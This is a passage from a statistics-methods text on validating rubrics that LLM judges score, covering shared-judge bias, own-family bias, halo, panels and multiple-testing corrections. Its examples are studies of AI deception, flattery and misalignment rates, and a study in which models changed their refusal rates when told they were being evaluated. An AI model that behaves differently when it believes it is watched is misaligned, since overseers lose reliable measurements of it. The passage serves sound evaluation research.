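Two measures can correlate because researchers obtained them in the same way. Psychologists call this general problem common method variance. For example, if employees rate both their boss and their own job satisfaction, cheerful people may give high ratings on both.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) explains that, under their rules, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those use the same method.

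In a rubric study the judges are the methods. Suppose judges A and B both score deception and flattery:

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deception by A, deception by B | 0.60 |
| Deception by A, flattery by A | 0.50 |
| Deception by A, flattery by B | 0.20 |

These results pass Campbell and Fiske's test, since 0.60 is higher than both 0.50 and 0.20. But the correlation between deception and flattery is 0.50 when one judge scores both and 0.20 when different judges do, so most of the 0.50 comes from using the same judge.

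*EviDial* (2026) applies the method to judgments of whether a conversation contains enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms of depression, using five protocols. Scores for the same symptom correlated at 0.74 across protocols, and scores for different symptoms correlated at 0.31 within a protocol. The gap was narrower for the Chinese-language conversations (0.84 and 0.51) than for the English ones (0.55 and 0.05). Subtracting each participant's average lowered the correlation between different symptoms from 0.31 to −0.07. This suggests that the original correlation came from some participants scoring higher on every symptom, though the subtraction itself also pushes such correlations below zero. *EviDial* does not treat the result as independent proof of validity.

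The correlations in the matrix also can't distinguish quality from a bias that affects every judge and every reference score equally. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) proves this for a model much like the one above, in which each judge's score is quality plus a shared error plus noise. If judges A and B both mistake curtness for deception, their agreement on deception will look like evidence of validity.

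### Four routes to a shared error

A judge that scores both the rubric and the behavior can distort both scores if its strictness changes during the study. Constant strictness does no harm if the judge scores everything, because it shifts every condition equally. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared successive versions of the same judge models on student essays and found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000. If a researcher scores the honest prompts before such an update and the deceptive ones after it, the rubric and behavior scores will shift together.

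Scoring the rubric and the outcome on the same transcript can also produce a misleading correlation, even with two judges. If the model misreads the task in one run, the transcript may contain both more warning signs and a false answer. The rubric item "the model states something it has reason to think false" and the outcome "the model gave a deceptive answer" may also depend on the same sentence. The researcher can avoid this by scoring the rubric on 25 transcripts from each prompt and the outcome on the other 25. Any correlation between the two sets of averages must then come from something about the prompts.

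A judge that can identify the condition may score the prompt instead of the behavior. Hiding the system prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did in Bloom, helps only if the judge can't infer it from the text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives a cautionary example, using answers written by either ChatGPT or Reddit users. A rule based only on each answer's source matched 68% of the human labels. The judges, which read the answers, matched between 65% and 72%, and none differed significantly from the rule. The judges may have ignored the source completely, but their accuracy on this set can't show whether they did.

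The last route is a family connection between the judge and the model that it scores.

### Judges from the target's own family

If a study uses one model under six prompts, a judge's leniency toward that model affects all six equally and doesn't change the correlation. In a study of several models, leniency toward one model family can create a correlation. Suppose half the models come from the judge's family, and the judge gives them 2 fewer warning signs and a deception rate 20 points lower than they deserve. If the two measures are otherwise unrelated, with standard deviations of 1.5 warning signs and 15 points within each half, the leniency alone will produce a correlation of 0.31.

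Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge in their study of emotional-support conversations. It scored its own conversations 1.42 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's on restraint in giving advice. To check whether the choice of judge affected this gain, they had other models rescore the same conversations, and it fell to 1.00 under GPT-5.4 and 0.38 under GLM-5. They conclude that the gain was partly real but substantially inflated by the judge's relation to the model.

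Another result in the same study makes this conclusion less certain. An instruction to listen instead of giving advice raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points according to Claude, but by only 1.67 according to GPT-5.4 and 1.50 according to GLM-5. The other two judges' average gain was therefore 46% of Claude's, close to the 49% for the Sonnet models, even though Claude is not related to GPT-5. Claude may use more of the scale on this item, and gains singled out for being large often shrink when measured again. Huang and colleagues call own-family bias in their data mild, at no more than 1.5 points on a 10-point scale, but a bias of that size could account for the whole gain of 1.42.

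A better test compares how different judges treat the same model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did this with judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. On average, a judge's support for its own family was 0.551, compared with 0.483 from the other three judges. The difference was positive in all four families and remained after controlling for quality, length and answer order.

Own-family bias does not always appear. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), Claude Code led a GPT-based agent by 18.2 points under a GPT judge and by 12.2 points under a Claude judge, so each judge's scores relatively favored the other family. *User as Code* (2026) first used a judge from the same family as the tested system, then rescored every answer with Claude. The rankings stayed the same, and on one benchmark the system's lead grew from 6.1 to 7.5 points. Both studies tested factual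 knowledge of projects or past conversations, and scoring that depends less on taste than judging deception does.

A judge can favor related models even when it doesn't recognize their output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The paper then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most of all for models from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, a judge that accepts a model's false statement as true will miss it both when scoring the rubric's warning signs and when scoring the behavior for deception.

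Switching to another provider does not fully solve this, because Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, even when their providers and architectures differ.

### When language models agree with each other but not with people

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions match their behavior, and looked for errors that language models share with each other but not with people. The self-descriptions are like the rubric scores in a validation study, and the ratings of behavior are like the outcome.

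Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each model then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts, which produced 2,500 samples of behavior. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the samples, but none rated models from its own provider. A group of 151 people also gave 906 ratings, covering 300 of the samples.

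Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average across the five traits. The models' self-descriptions barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. Responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, gave the most worrying pattern:

| Ratings of responsiveness | Correlation across 25 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description and judges | 0.53 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
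| Self-description and humans | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Humans and judges | 0.59 | 0.06 to 0.86 |

A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have reported a correlation of 0.53 with self-description and probably concluded that the questionnaire works. Length and formatting don't explain this correlation, which rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them and for exclamation marks. The judges did respond to length when rating another trait, verbosity. Those ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

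The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but it is the most striking result among five traits. If there were no real effects, at least one of five independent tests would give a *p*-value that low about 19% of the time. The human ratings were also noisier. Contreras's correction for noise in both measures raises the 0.18 to 0.26, still well below 0.53.

#### Testing for a single common factor

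A simpler explanation is that all three measures reflect one thing, real responsiveness, with different amounts of noise. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the correlations of the self-description, the judges' ratings and the human ratings with this common factor, and suppose none of them is negative. If nothing else connects the measures, then

$$r_{self,human} = ac \qquad r_{self,judge} = ab \qquad r_{human,judge} = bc$$

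Multiplying the last two gives *ab*²*c*. Since *b* can't exceed 1, this product can't exceed *ac*, so

$$r_{self,human} \geq r_{self,judge} \times r_{human,judge}$$

With the unrounded figures, the right side is about 0.32, but the observed correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings is only 0.18. Random noise in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall on its own, because it lowers *c*, which appears on both sides. If the shortfall is real, something besides responsiveness connects the self-descriptions with the judges' ratings, perhaps a shared idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

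With 25 models, however, the 95% interval for the shortfall of 0.14 runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07. Since the interval includes zero, Contreras cannot exclude a single common factor and calls the pattern "suggestive, not established". Excluding zero would take about 60 models if the shortfall stayed the same size.

### Why adding judges helps less than expected

Researchers often replace a single judge with a panel, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. That works only to the extent that the errors are independent. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

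$$k_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. This formula is named after the statistician Leslie Kish. It divides the number of judges by the design effect, just as the calculation for clustered transcripts divided the number of transcripts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge's answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of these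 errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by using five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges chose the better of two responses, and a choice that contradicted the dataset's trusted preference label counted as an error. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of all comparisons, one system looked significantly better when the votes were treated as independent, but the proper test, which accounts for their dependence, found no significant difference.

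A panel with a higher effective number of judges can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested three frontier models from different providers. The models' errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but they made far fewer errors than the ten open-weight judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the open-weight judges on the same items, counting ties as wrong.

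For shared-judge variance, the errors that all judges have in common matter most. Return to a score with 50% signal, 30% impression and 20% noise, and suppose that 12 of the 30 points of impression are common to all language models and 18 belong to the individual judge. If the true correlation is zero, the observed correlation depends on who scores what:

| Who scores the rubric and the outcome | Correlation between unrelated quantities |
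|---|---|
| The same judge for both | 0.30 |
| The same panel of nine for both | 0.21 |
| A different panel of nine for each | 0.18 |
| A different single judge for each | 0.12 |

Using one judge for the rubric and a different one for the behavior produces less false correlation than using two separate panels. Averaging over nine judges removes most of the noise and individual leanings but keeps the impression they have in common, which then makes up more of the averaged score. Panels also make real correlations easier to see, so they are still useful, but they can't correct an error their members share.

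### Halo and items that influence each other

The halo effect is shared-judge variance within the rubric. A weak halo in each item can become a strong one in the total, because the judge's overall impression adds up across items while the differences between items largely cancel out. If that impression accounts for only 10% of the variance in each of 12 items, and the rest is uncorrelated across items, the impression accounts for 57% of the variance in their sum.

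Sunkavalli measured halo in 12 judge models that scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills. Halo here is the correlation between a judge's scores on different skills that remains after a statistical model removes the effects of essay quality and judge strictness. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Scoring each skill in a separate call lowered halo for five of the six cheaper judges tested, and the median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. About half the halo therefore remained even when a judge had no access to its other scores.

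Human raters show halo too. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judge models had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the two groups scored different essays with different scoring guides. After seeing this result, Sunkavalli ran a check with the same essays and traits, and no judge had more halo than the higher of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open. The measure is also unstable, so halo figures from different studies can't be compared. The same human raters had values from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

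A judge's verdict on one item can also depend on which other items it scores at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint scoring of medical conversations, with up to ten rubric items each. For Qwen3-32B, about 11% of individual verdicts differed between the two methods, and only 36% of conversations received exactly the same verdicts both ways. Random variation can't explain this, because all the judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task.

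The paper describes four ways to test for interference: compare separate with joint scoring, remove some items, reorder them, or add irrelevant ones. A rubric researcher could run all four on 50 transcripts. If the judge scores the outcome in the same call as the rubric items, the test should include the outcome too, because a judge that has just marked eight warning signs as present may be more likely to label the answer deceptive. Separate scoring is more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both separate and joint scoring on seven sets of graded items, and with both methods the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

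### What each remedy removes

The remedies below run from the most to the least thorough.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based outcome | Any judge's impression of the outcome | Mistakes in the rule, and chance events in a shared transcript |
| Human ratings of the outcome for a subset | Errors that only language models make | Errors that people share with models, and human noise |
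| Unrelated judges for rubric and outcome | Each judge's own leanings, including toward its family | Errors common to language models |
| Blinding | Direct knowledge of the condition | Clues in the text |
| Separate calls | The influence of one verdict on the next | The judge's impression of the transcript |

A scoring rule works well when the facts are on record. If a coding model runs tests and then reports the result, a program can compare the report with the log. Rules that count words are riskier. Contreras counted phrases that seemed to signal refusal and checked the count against human ratings before using it. Models with more of these phrases were rated *less* guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras did not interpret the count.

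Human ratings need enough raters to be informative. In Contreras's study, the ratings' reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait, which limits how strongly anything can correlate with them. Human raters can also share the judges' biases. Sunkavalli calls such a reference contaminated and shows that treating it as clean can hide the shared bias. Raters who see a judge's verdict before giving their own would contaminate the reference directly, so the researcher should hide those verdicts from them.

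Judges from different providers can still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were much less accurate. The best choice is a pair of judges that are both accurate on a set of human-labeled transcripts but make different mistakes on them.

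Blinding should hide the condition, the model's name and any earlier scores from the judge. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of laboratory planning, used a second judge that did not see the reported outcomes. This judge agreed with those outcomes on 89.7% of pass/fail decisions (99.3% on the six tasks with experimental records and 84.4% on the other nine). It also declined to grade 63 of 450 attempts because of its own safety policy. In a safety study, a judge may decline to grade the transcripts with the worst behavior, so the researcher should report refusals for each condition. To check whether blinding worked, the researcher can ask the judge to guess the condition after it has finished scoring. If it guesses correctly far more often than chance, the text revealed the condition, though the cause may be the behavior itself, such as an obvious lie.

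### When a shared judge is acceptable

Using one judge for both measures costs little, and the resulting correlation may be entirely real. Judges' ratings often agree with people's. In Contreras's data, human and judge ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.59, and correcting for noise in the human ratings raises this to about 0.86. Sunkavalli found that the best judge models correlated with a trained human rater at 0.51 to 0.69 on four sets of English essays, while two trained raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the best judge agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did. Two judges may also agree with each other more than with human labels simply because the labels are noisy.

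Good agreement with humans on the outcome doesn't rule out shared-judge variance. If a judge's outcome scores correlate at 0.86 with noise-free human ratings, 26% of the variance in those scores is still unexplained. If that remainder is the judge's private impression, and the same impression makes up 30% of the variance in its rubric scores, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.28 even if the rubric is unrelated to anything that people see.

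The researcher can estimate the judge-specific part by having judges A and B each score both measures. This gives two same-judge correlations and two in which one judge scored the rubric and the other scored the behavior. If the same-judge correlations are 0.90 and 0.88 and the split-judge ones are 0.86 and 0.85, using the same judge made little difference. If the split-judge ones are instead 0.50 and 0.55, most of the agreement depends on using the same judge. Comparing all four keeps the researcher from mistaking extra noise in judge B's scores for proof that judge A is biased.

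Detecting errors that both judges share requires human ratings. People would rate the outcome for perhaps 120 transcripts, 20 from each prompt, without seeing any scores. For each prompt, the researcher would then look at the transcripts that people called honest and compare the rubric scores of those the judge called deceptive with the scores of the rest. If the judge's false alarms average 7 warning signs and the other honest transcripts average 4, the rubric score is predicting both the judge's mistakes and the model's behavior. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should have a second person reread the false alarms, since the first rater may have missed a lie that the judge caught.

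## Testing many rubric items at once

So far the analysis of the invented study has used only the total number of warning signs and the rate of deceptive answers. Correlating each of the 12 items with each of the three outcomes takes 12 × 3 = 36 tests. A researcher might then report only the strongest correlation in the abstract, writing "item 7 predicts deception (*r* = 0.90, *p* = 0.015)".

If the rubric predicts nothing, 36 tests at the 5% level will produce 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

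With six conditions, the false positives are also large. For an item and an outcome that are unrelated and follow bell curves, the probability that the correlation is weaker than *c* in either direction is

$$P(|r| < c) = \frac{3c - c^3}{2}$$

For *c* = 0.80 this is (2.4 − 0.512)/2 = 0.944. The probability that 12 unrelated items all stay below 0.80 is 0.944¹², or 0.50, so even with a single outcome, the best of them reaches 0.80 in half of all studies. With 36 independent tests, the strongest correlation has a median of 0.885, and there is a 41% chance that at least one reaches 0.90. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore hardly any evidence of a relation if it is the best of 36, though it would be fairly good evidence if the researcher had planned only that test.

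### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 36 tests, an item passes only if its *p*-value is at most 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The chance of at least one false positive across the 36 tests is then at most 5%, however the items are related. Statisticians call the set of tests a family and this chance the family-wise error rate.

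Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never stricter. The researcher sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1), stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. That item and all later ones are not significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the items that pass. With *m* items, it compares the *k*-th smallest *p*-value with *k* × 0.05/*m* and finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its limit. That item passes, as do all items with smaller *p*-values.

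Here are five invented items from a larger study:

| Rubric item | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a mistake | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| States a known falsehood | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Avoids a direct question | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Overstates its confidence | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Flatters the user | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

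Bonferroni passes one item. Holm passes two and stops at the third, because its p-value of 0.032 is above the limit of 0.0167. Benjamini-Hochberg passes four. The third item misses its limit, but the fourth meets its limit, and the method also passes every item with a smaller p-value.

The choice of correction procedure can determine whether a published result is significant. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ran one test on each of six medical language models, and the second-smallest *p*-value was 0.011. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction raised it to 0.033, which is still significant, but Holm's raised it to 0.055, which isn't. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), 17 of 90 tests were significant after Benjamini-Hochberg but only five after Holm. That paper treats the Holm results as confirmatory and the others as exploratory, which seems a sensible way to report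 both. With strong effects and enough data, the choice may not matter. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared AI and human consultations on 21 rubric items over 58 cases, and both procedures led to the same conclusions.

### Why no item can pass with six conditions

With six conditions, the smallest two-sided *p*-value a rank-based permutation test can give is 0.0028, which is twice the Bonferroni limit for 36 tests. Even an item that ranked all six prompts in the order of their deception rates would fail. It would also fail Holm's correction, which has the same first limit. With seven conditions an item could pass, but only by ranking all seven perfectly.

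The ordinary significance test for a correlation has no such floor. It would pass an item at a correlation of about 0.97, but it assumes the averages follow a bell curve, and six averages are too few to check this.

A stranger problem with Benjamini-Hochberg is that an item can pass only because a near-copy of it also has a perfect ranking. The limit for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/36 = 0.0028, so one item with a perfect ranking fails but two such items both pass, even if the second adds almost no evidence.

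### A permutation test on the largest correlation

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a correction that takes account of how similar the items are. It asks how often the best item would do this well if the outcomes were shuffled among the conditions. For three invented items in the six-prompt study, the ranks might be:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Rank correlation with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
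| Deception rate | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | |
| Item 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.89 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.77 |

For each of the 720 possible orders of the deception ranks, the researcher calculates all three correlations and keeps the largest absolute value. The corrected *p*-value for item 1 is the share of orders in which this value is at least 0.94.

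Each item reaches 0.94 in 12 of the 720 orders, so its uncorrected *p*-value is 0.017. At least one of the three items reaches 0.94 in 26 orders, so the *p*-value corrected for testing all three is 0.036. Bonferroni gives 0.050, which would be exact if no two items reached 0.94 in the same order, since the total would then be 36 orders. The total is smaller here because the items are similar, and two or three of them reach 0.94 in some of the same orders. If the three items had identical ranks, the total would be 12, and testing all three would not raise the *p*-value.

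To cover three outcomes, the researcher shuffles them across conditions, keeping each condition's three outcomes together. A perfect ranking can then be significant even among 36 tests if many of the items rank the conditions the same way. For example, if the 12 items produced only four different rankings, the *p*-value would be at most 24/720 = 0.033.

When items are correlated, Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but become stricter than necessary. Benjamini-Hochberg generally still works for items that rise and fall together, but its 5% limit is an average over many studies. With strongly correlated items, most studies will have no false positives and a few will have many. If all 12 items were identical and the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive without correction would fall from 84% to 14%. The average number would stay at 1.8, because each false positive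 would come with 11 copies. The Benjamini-Yekutieli adjustment, a stricter variant of Benjamini-Hochberg, is valid under any kind of dependence. *HistGramBench* (2026) notes this and applies the adjustment to 15 comparisons of models. For 36 tests, it makes every limit about four times as strict.

### How correlated rubric items are

Rubric items tend to be strongly correlated, even when their designers tried to keep them separate. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants scored 210 reports by AI research agents on five items. A senior consultant had revised the rubric to keep the items from overlapping, but the correlations between them still averaged about 0.60. They ranged from 0.45, for accurate data and usable format, to 0.74, for accurate data and correct calculations.

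Asthana and colleagues suggest that two or three factors underlie the five items, but their published correlations fit one dominant factor at least as well. A single component (a weighted sum of the items) would account for about 68% of the variance, and the next for only about 13%.

The emotional-support rubric of Huang and colleagues is similar. The first component accounted for 71% of the variance across the original nine items, and 67% across the seven that remained after they dropped the two most redundant. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one overall quality score explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of item verdicts on several datasets.

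Item scores may correlate because of halo, but also because the behaviors they measure really do occur together. Sunkavalli found that judge models' raw scores for different essay skills correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, and attributed most of this to students being good at several skills at once. Similarly, a model that lies about its test results will probably also hide its mistakes.

When rubric items correlate with one another, whatever the cause, one item's correlation with deception may reveal little about that item in particular. Suppose a general tendency toward dishonesty produces all 12 warning signs, so that any two correlate at 0.60. Each item then correlates with the tendency at √0.60 ≈ 0.77. If the tendency correlates with deception at 0.80, every item correlates with deception at 0.77 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62, even though no item has a separate connection to deception. Chance then determines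 which item has the highest correlation in the sample. If it is item 7, the report that "item 7 predicts deception" is true, but the other 11 items predict it equally well.

The researcher can check whether item 7 helps predict the deception rate beyond what the other 11 items predict. She uses the total of those 11 to predict both item 7 and the deception rate, then correlates the two sets of residuals. In this example, the correlation falls from 0.62 to about 0.09.

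### Testing the total, a few factors or every item

The fewer scores the researcher tests, the weaker the correlation that can pass. The last two columns of this table give the correlation that passes Bonferroni under the ordinary test:

| Scores tested against three outcomes | Tests | Limit for *p* | Six conditions | 30 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 3 | 0.017 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Three factors | 9 | 0.0056 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
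| Each of 12 items | 36 | 0.0014 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The total score in the invented study is just significant, with a corrected *p*-value of 3 × 0.015 = 0.045. The total is also more reliable than any single item, because errors in separate items partly cancel. In a study with few conditions, it is usually the only score worth testing formally.

But a total can hide a large change in one item. When Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the average over nine items fell by 0.32 points on a 10-point scale, while one of those items, restraint in giving advice, fell by 2.44 points.

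Testing a few factors is a reasonable compromise if the researcher can identify them beforehand. Six conditions are too few to identify them, because the averages for 12 items across six conditions can vary in at most five independent directions, whatever the items measure. A few hundred transcripts from ordinary models are a better source. They require no outcome data, and the researcher can choose the factors before looking at the designed conditions.

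Testing each item beyond the total is the most informative analysis, but it also requires the most data. With six conditions, the correlation left after accounting for the total would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, even without a correction for multiple tests. Detecting a true leftover correlation of 0.30 with 80% power would take about 86 conditions.

Studies with thousands of cases can test items one by one. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested items from a 24-item rubric for coding agents against four outcomes, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On two benchmarks, failures such as insufficient testing were associated with success rates 15 to 21 percentage points lower, and these effects easily remained significant after the correction. Fewer items were significant in data from real use, where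 the outcomes were noisier. The *p*-values for those data are probably still too small, because the tests treat pieces of work as independent even when they contributed to the same project change and so share one label for whether it was accepted.

No correction for multiple comparisons can fix a test whose outcome is partly defined by the item being tested. Asthana and colleagues correlated each rubric item with whether a report was acceptable, and all the correlations, from 0.34 to 0.55, remained significant after Bonferroni correction. But they had defined an acceptable report partly by its average score on the same items, so positive correlations were almost guaranteed.

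#### A prompt that works although none of its parts passes

The opposite can also happen, where the whole has a clear effect but no single part does. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, studied a note telling models that they were in an evaluation, that safety researchers would review their answers, and that someone would compare the answers with behavior in deployment. Six models answered safety-related prompts with a neutral instruction, with each claim alone, and with the full note.

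The full note lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 10.4) and raised Qwen3's by 5.4 points (1.4 to 9.4). The other four models showed no detectable change. Before the data came in, Jonnalagadda preregistered two families of tests for the separate claims, one with 12 tests and the other with six. None of the 18 results was significant after Holm correction, but the three separate effects added up to −7.7 points for Opus and +5.1 for Qwen3, close to the effect of the full note.

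All 18 intervals included zero even before correction, so the correction doesn't explain the lack of significant results. The effects were too small for the sample to detect reliably. If each claim accounted for a third of the change in Opus, and the study measured its effect as precisely as the full note's, the chance of detecting that effect was about 22% without correction and 5% at Holm's first threshold. Jonnalagadda says the data are consistent with a sum of small effects but don't prove it. Similarly, twelve weak warning signs in a rubric may add up to a useful total even if none is detectable on its own.

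### Tests that nobody counts

The figure of 36 is correct only if the researcher scored the transcripts in one way. The researcher also has to choose a judge, a cutoff and a method of combining scores, and trying several options before reporting one adds tests that don't appear in the paper.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by rescoring the same answers from the model they trained on unpopular tastes. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent enough and its alignment score fell below 30 out of 100. They varied the judge, how they treated scores exactly on a cutoff, and whether they used the judge's most likely score or a probability-weighted average of its possible scores.

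| Judge and scoring method | Borderline scores excluded | Borderline scores included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, score as given | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The highest misalignment rate is more than three times the lowest, and every row is defensible. The borderline rule matters because judges often give round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30. It doesn't change the second row because a weighted average is hardly ever a whole number. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues recommend weighted averages for that reason, but OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate them for GPT-5 mini.

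These choices can also change a correlation, because they don't shift every condition equally. Including borderline scores raised the rate by 15 points (from 26.9% to 42.0%) for a model trained on a legal dataset, but by 6 points for the model with unpopular tastes, so the gap between them grew from 23 points to 32. With two judges, two borderline rules and two ways of combining scores, the 36 tests could become 288. Many would be nearly identical, so the chance of a false positive would rise by much less than eightfold, but a reader who sees only one result can't tell by how much.

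In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from social science with 18 language models and several wordings of the prompt. Where human labels gave no significant result, a researcher free to choose among the models and prompts could get one in 94.4% of cases. Some of these may be real effects that the human labels missed, but probably not many. Even without a deliberate search for significance, about 31% of conclusions from the best models differed from those based on human labels, more often because the model's labels hid an effect than because they created one.

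Checking a judge's accuracy is a weak safeguard. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers were correct. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but a more detailed prompt lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to preregister the model and prompt and to report every combination they tried. Researchers testing a rubric can do this with little effort by choosing one scoring method in advance and reporting the other methods' results in an appendix.

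### Why the best item shrinks

Even if the winning item is a real predictor, its observed correlation will usually be higher than its true one, because the researcher picked it for a high correlation that was partly due to chance. Suppose all 12 items truly correlate with deception at 0.50 across conditions, and their sampling errors are unrelated. With six conditions, the best of the 12 will typically show a correlation of about 0.90. In six new conditions, the same item would be expected to show about 0.50. Correcting for multiple tests changes the *p*-value but not the inflated estimate.

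Huang and colleagues saw the inflation when they tested 31 candidate items to add to their rubric, measuring how much each helped to separate the models. The gains looked about eight times as large on the data used to choose items as on held-out data, where no candidate improved on the existing items.

In a similar case from Jonnalagadda's study, Qwen3's reasoning sometimes included a remark that it was probably being tested. On safety prompts where the note triggered such a remark, refusals seemed to rise by 22 points more than on other prompts (interval 1 to 43). This was one of several analyses, and a looser definition of the remark gave only 12 points, with an interval that included zero. Jonnalagadda then preregistered a repeat on new prompts with a larger sample. The difference was −1.7 points (interval −17.5 to 13.9), and Jonnalagadda now treats the first result as a false positive.

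The remedy is to choose items using some conditions and test them on others. With 24 conditions, the researcher could use 12 to find the best item and the other 12 for a single test, which would need a correlation of only 0.58 to be significant. Variants of the same prompt should stay in the same half. Six conditions are too few to split, since three conditions can't give a rank-based *p*-value below 0.33.

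Splitting the transcripts into two halves doesn't solve the problem if both halves use the same six prompts. If an odd phrase in prompt F triggers item 7, it will do so in both halves. It is better to predict each condition from the other five, choosing the best item again each time using only those five. Choosing item 7 on all six conditions first would let the held-out condition influence the choice.

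### Deciding which tests form a family

The result of a multiple-testing correction depends on which tests the researcher counts together. Under Holm's method, an item with a *p*-value of 0.012 is significant if that is the smallest of four *p*-values, where the limit is 0.0125, but not if it is the smallest of five, where the limit is 0.01. A researcher who tested five items could therefore make this one significant by dropping an item that was clearly not significant after seeing the results.

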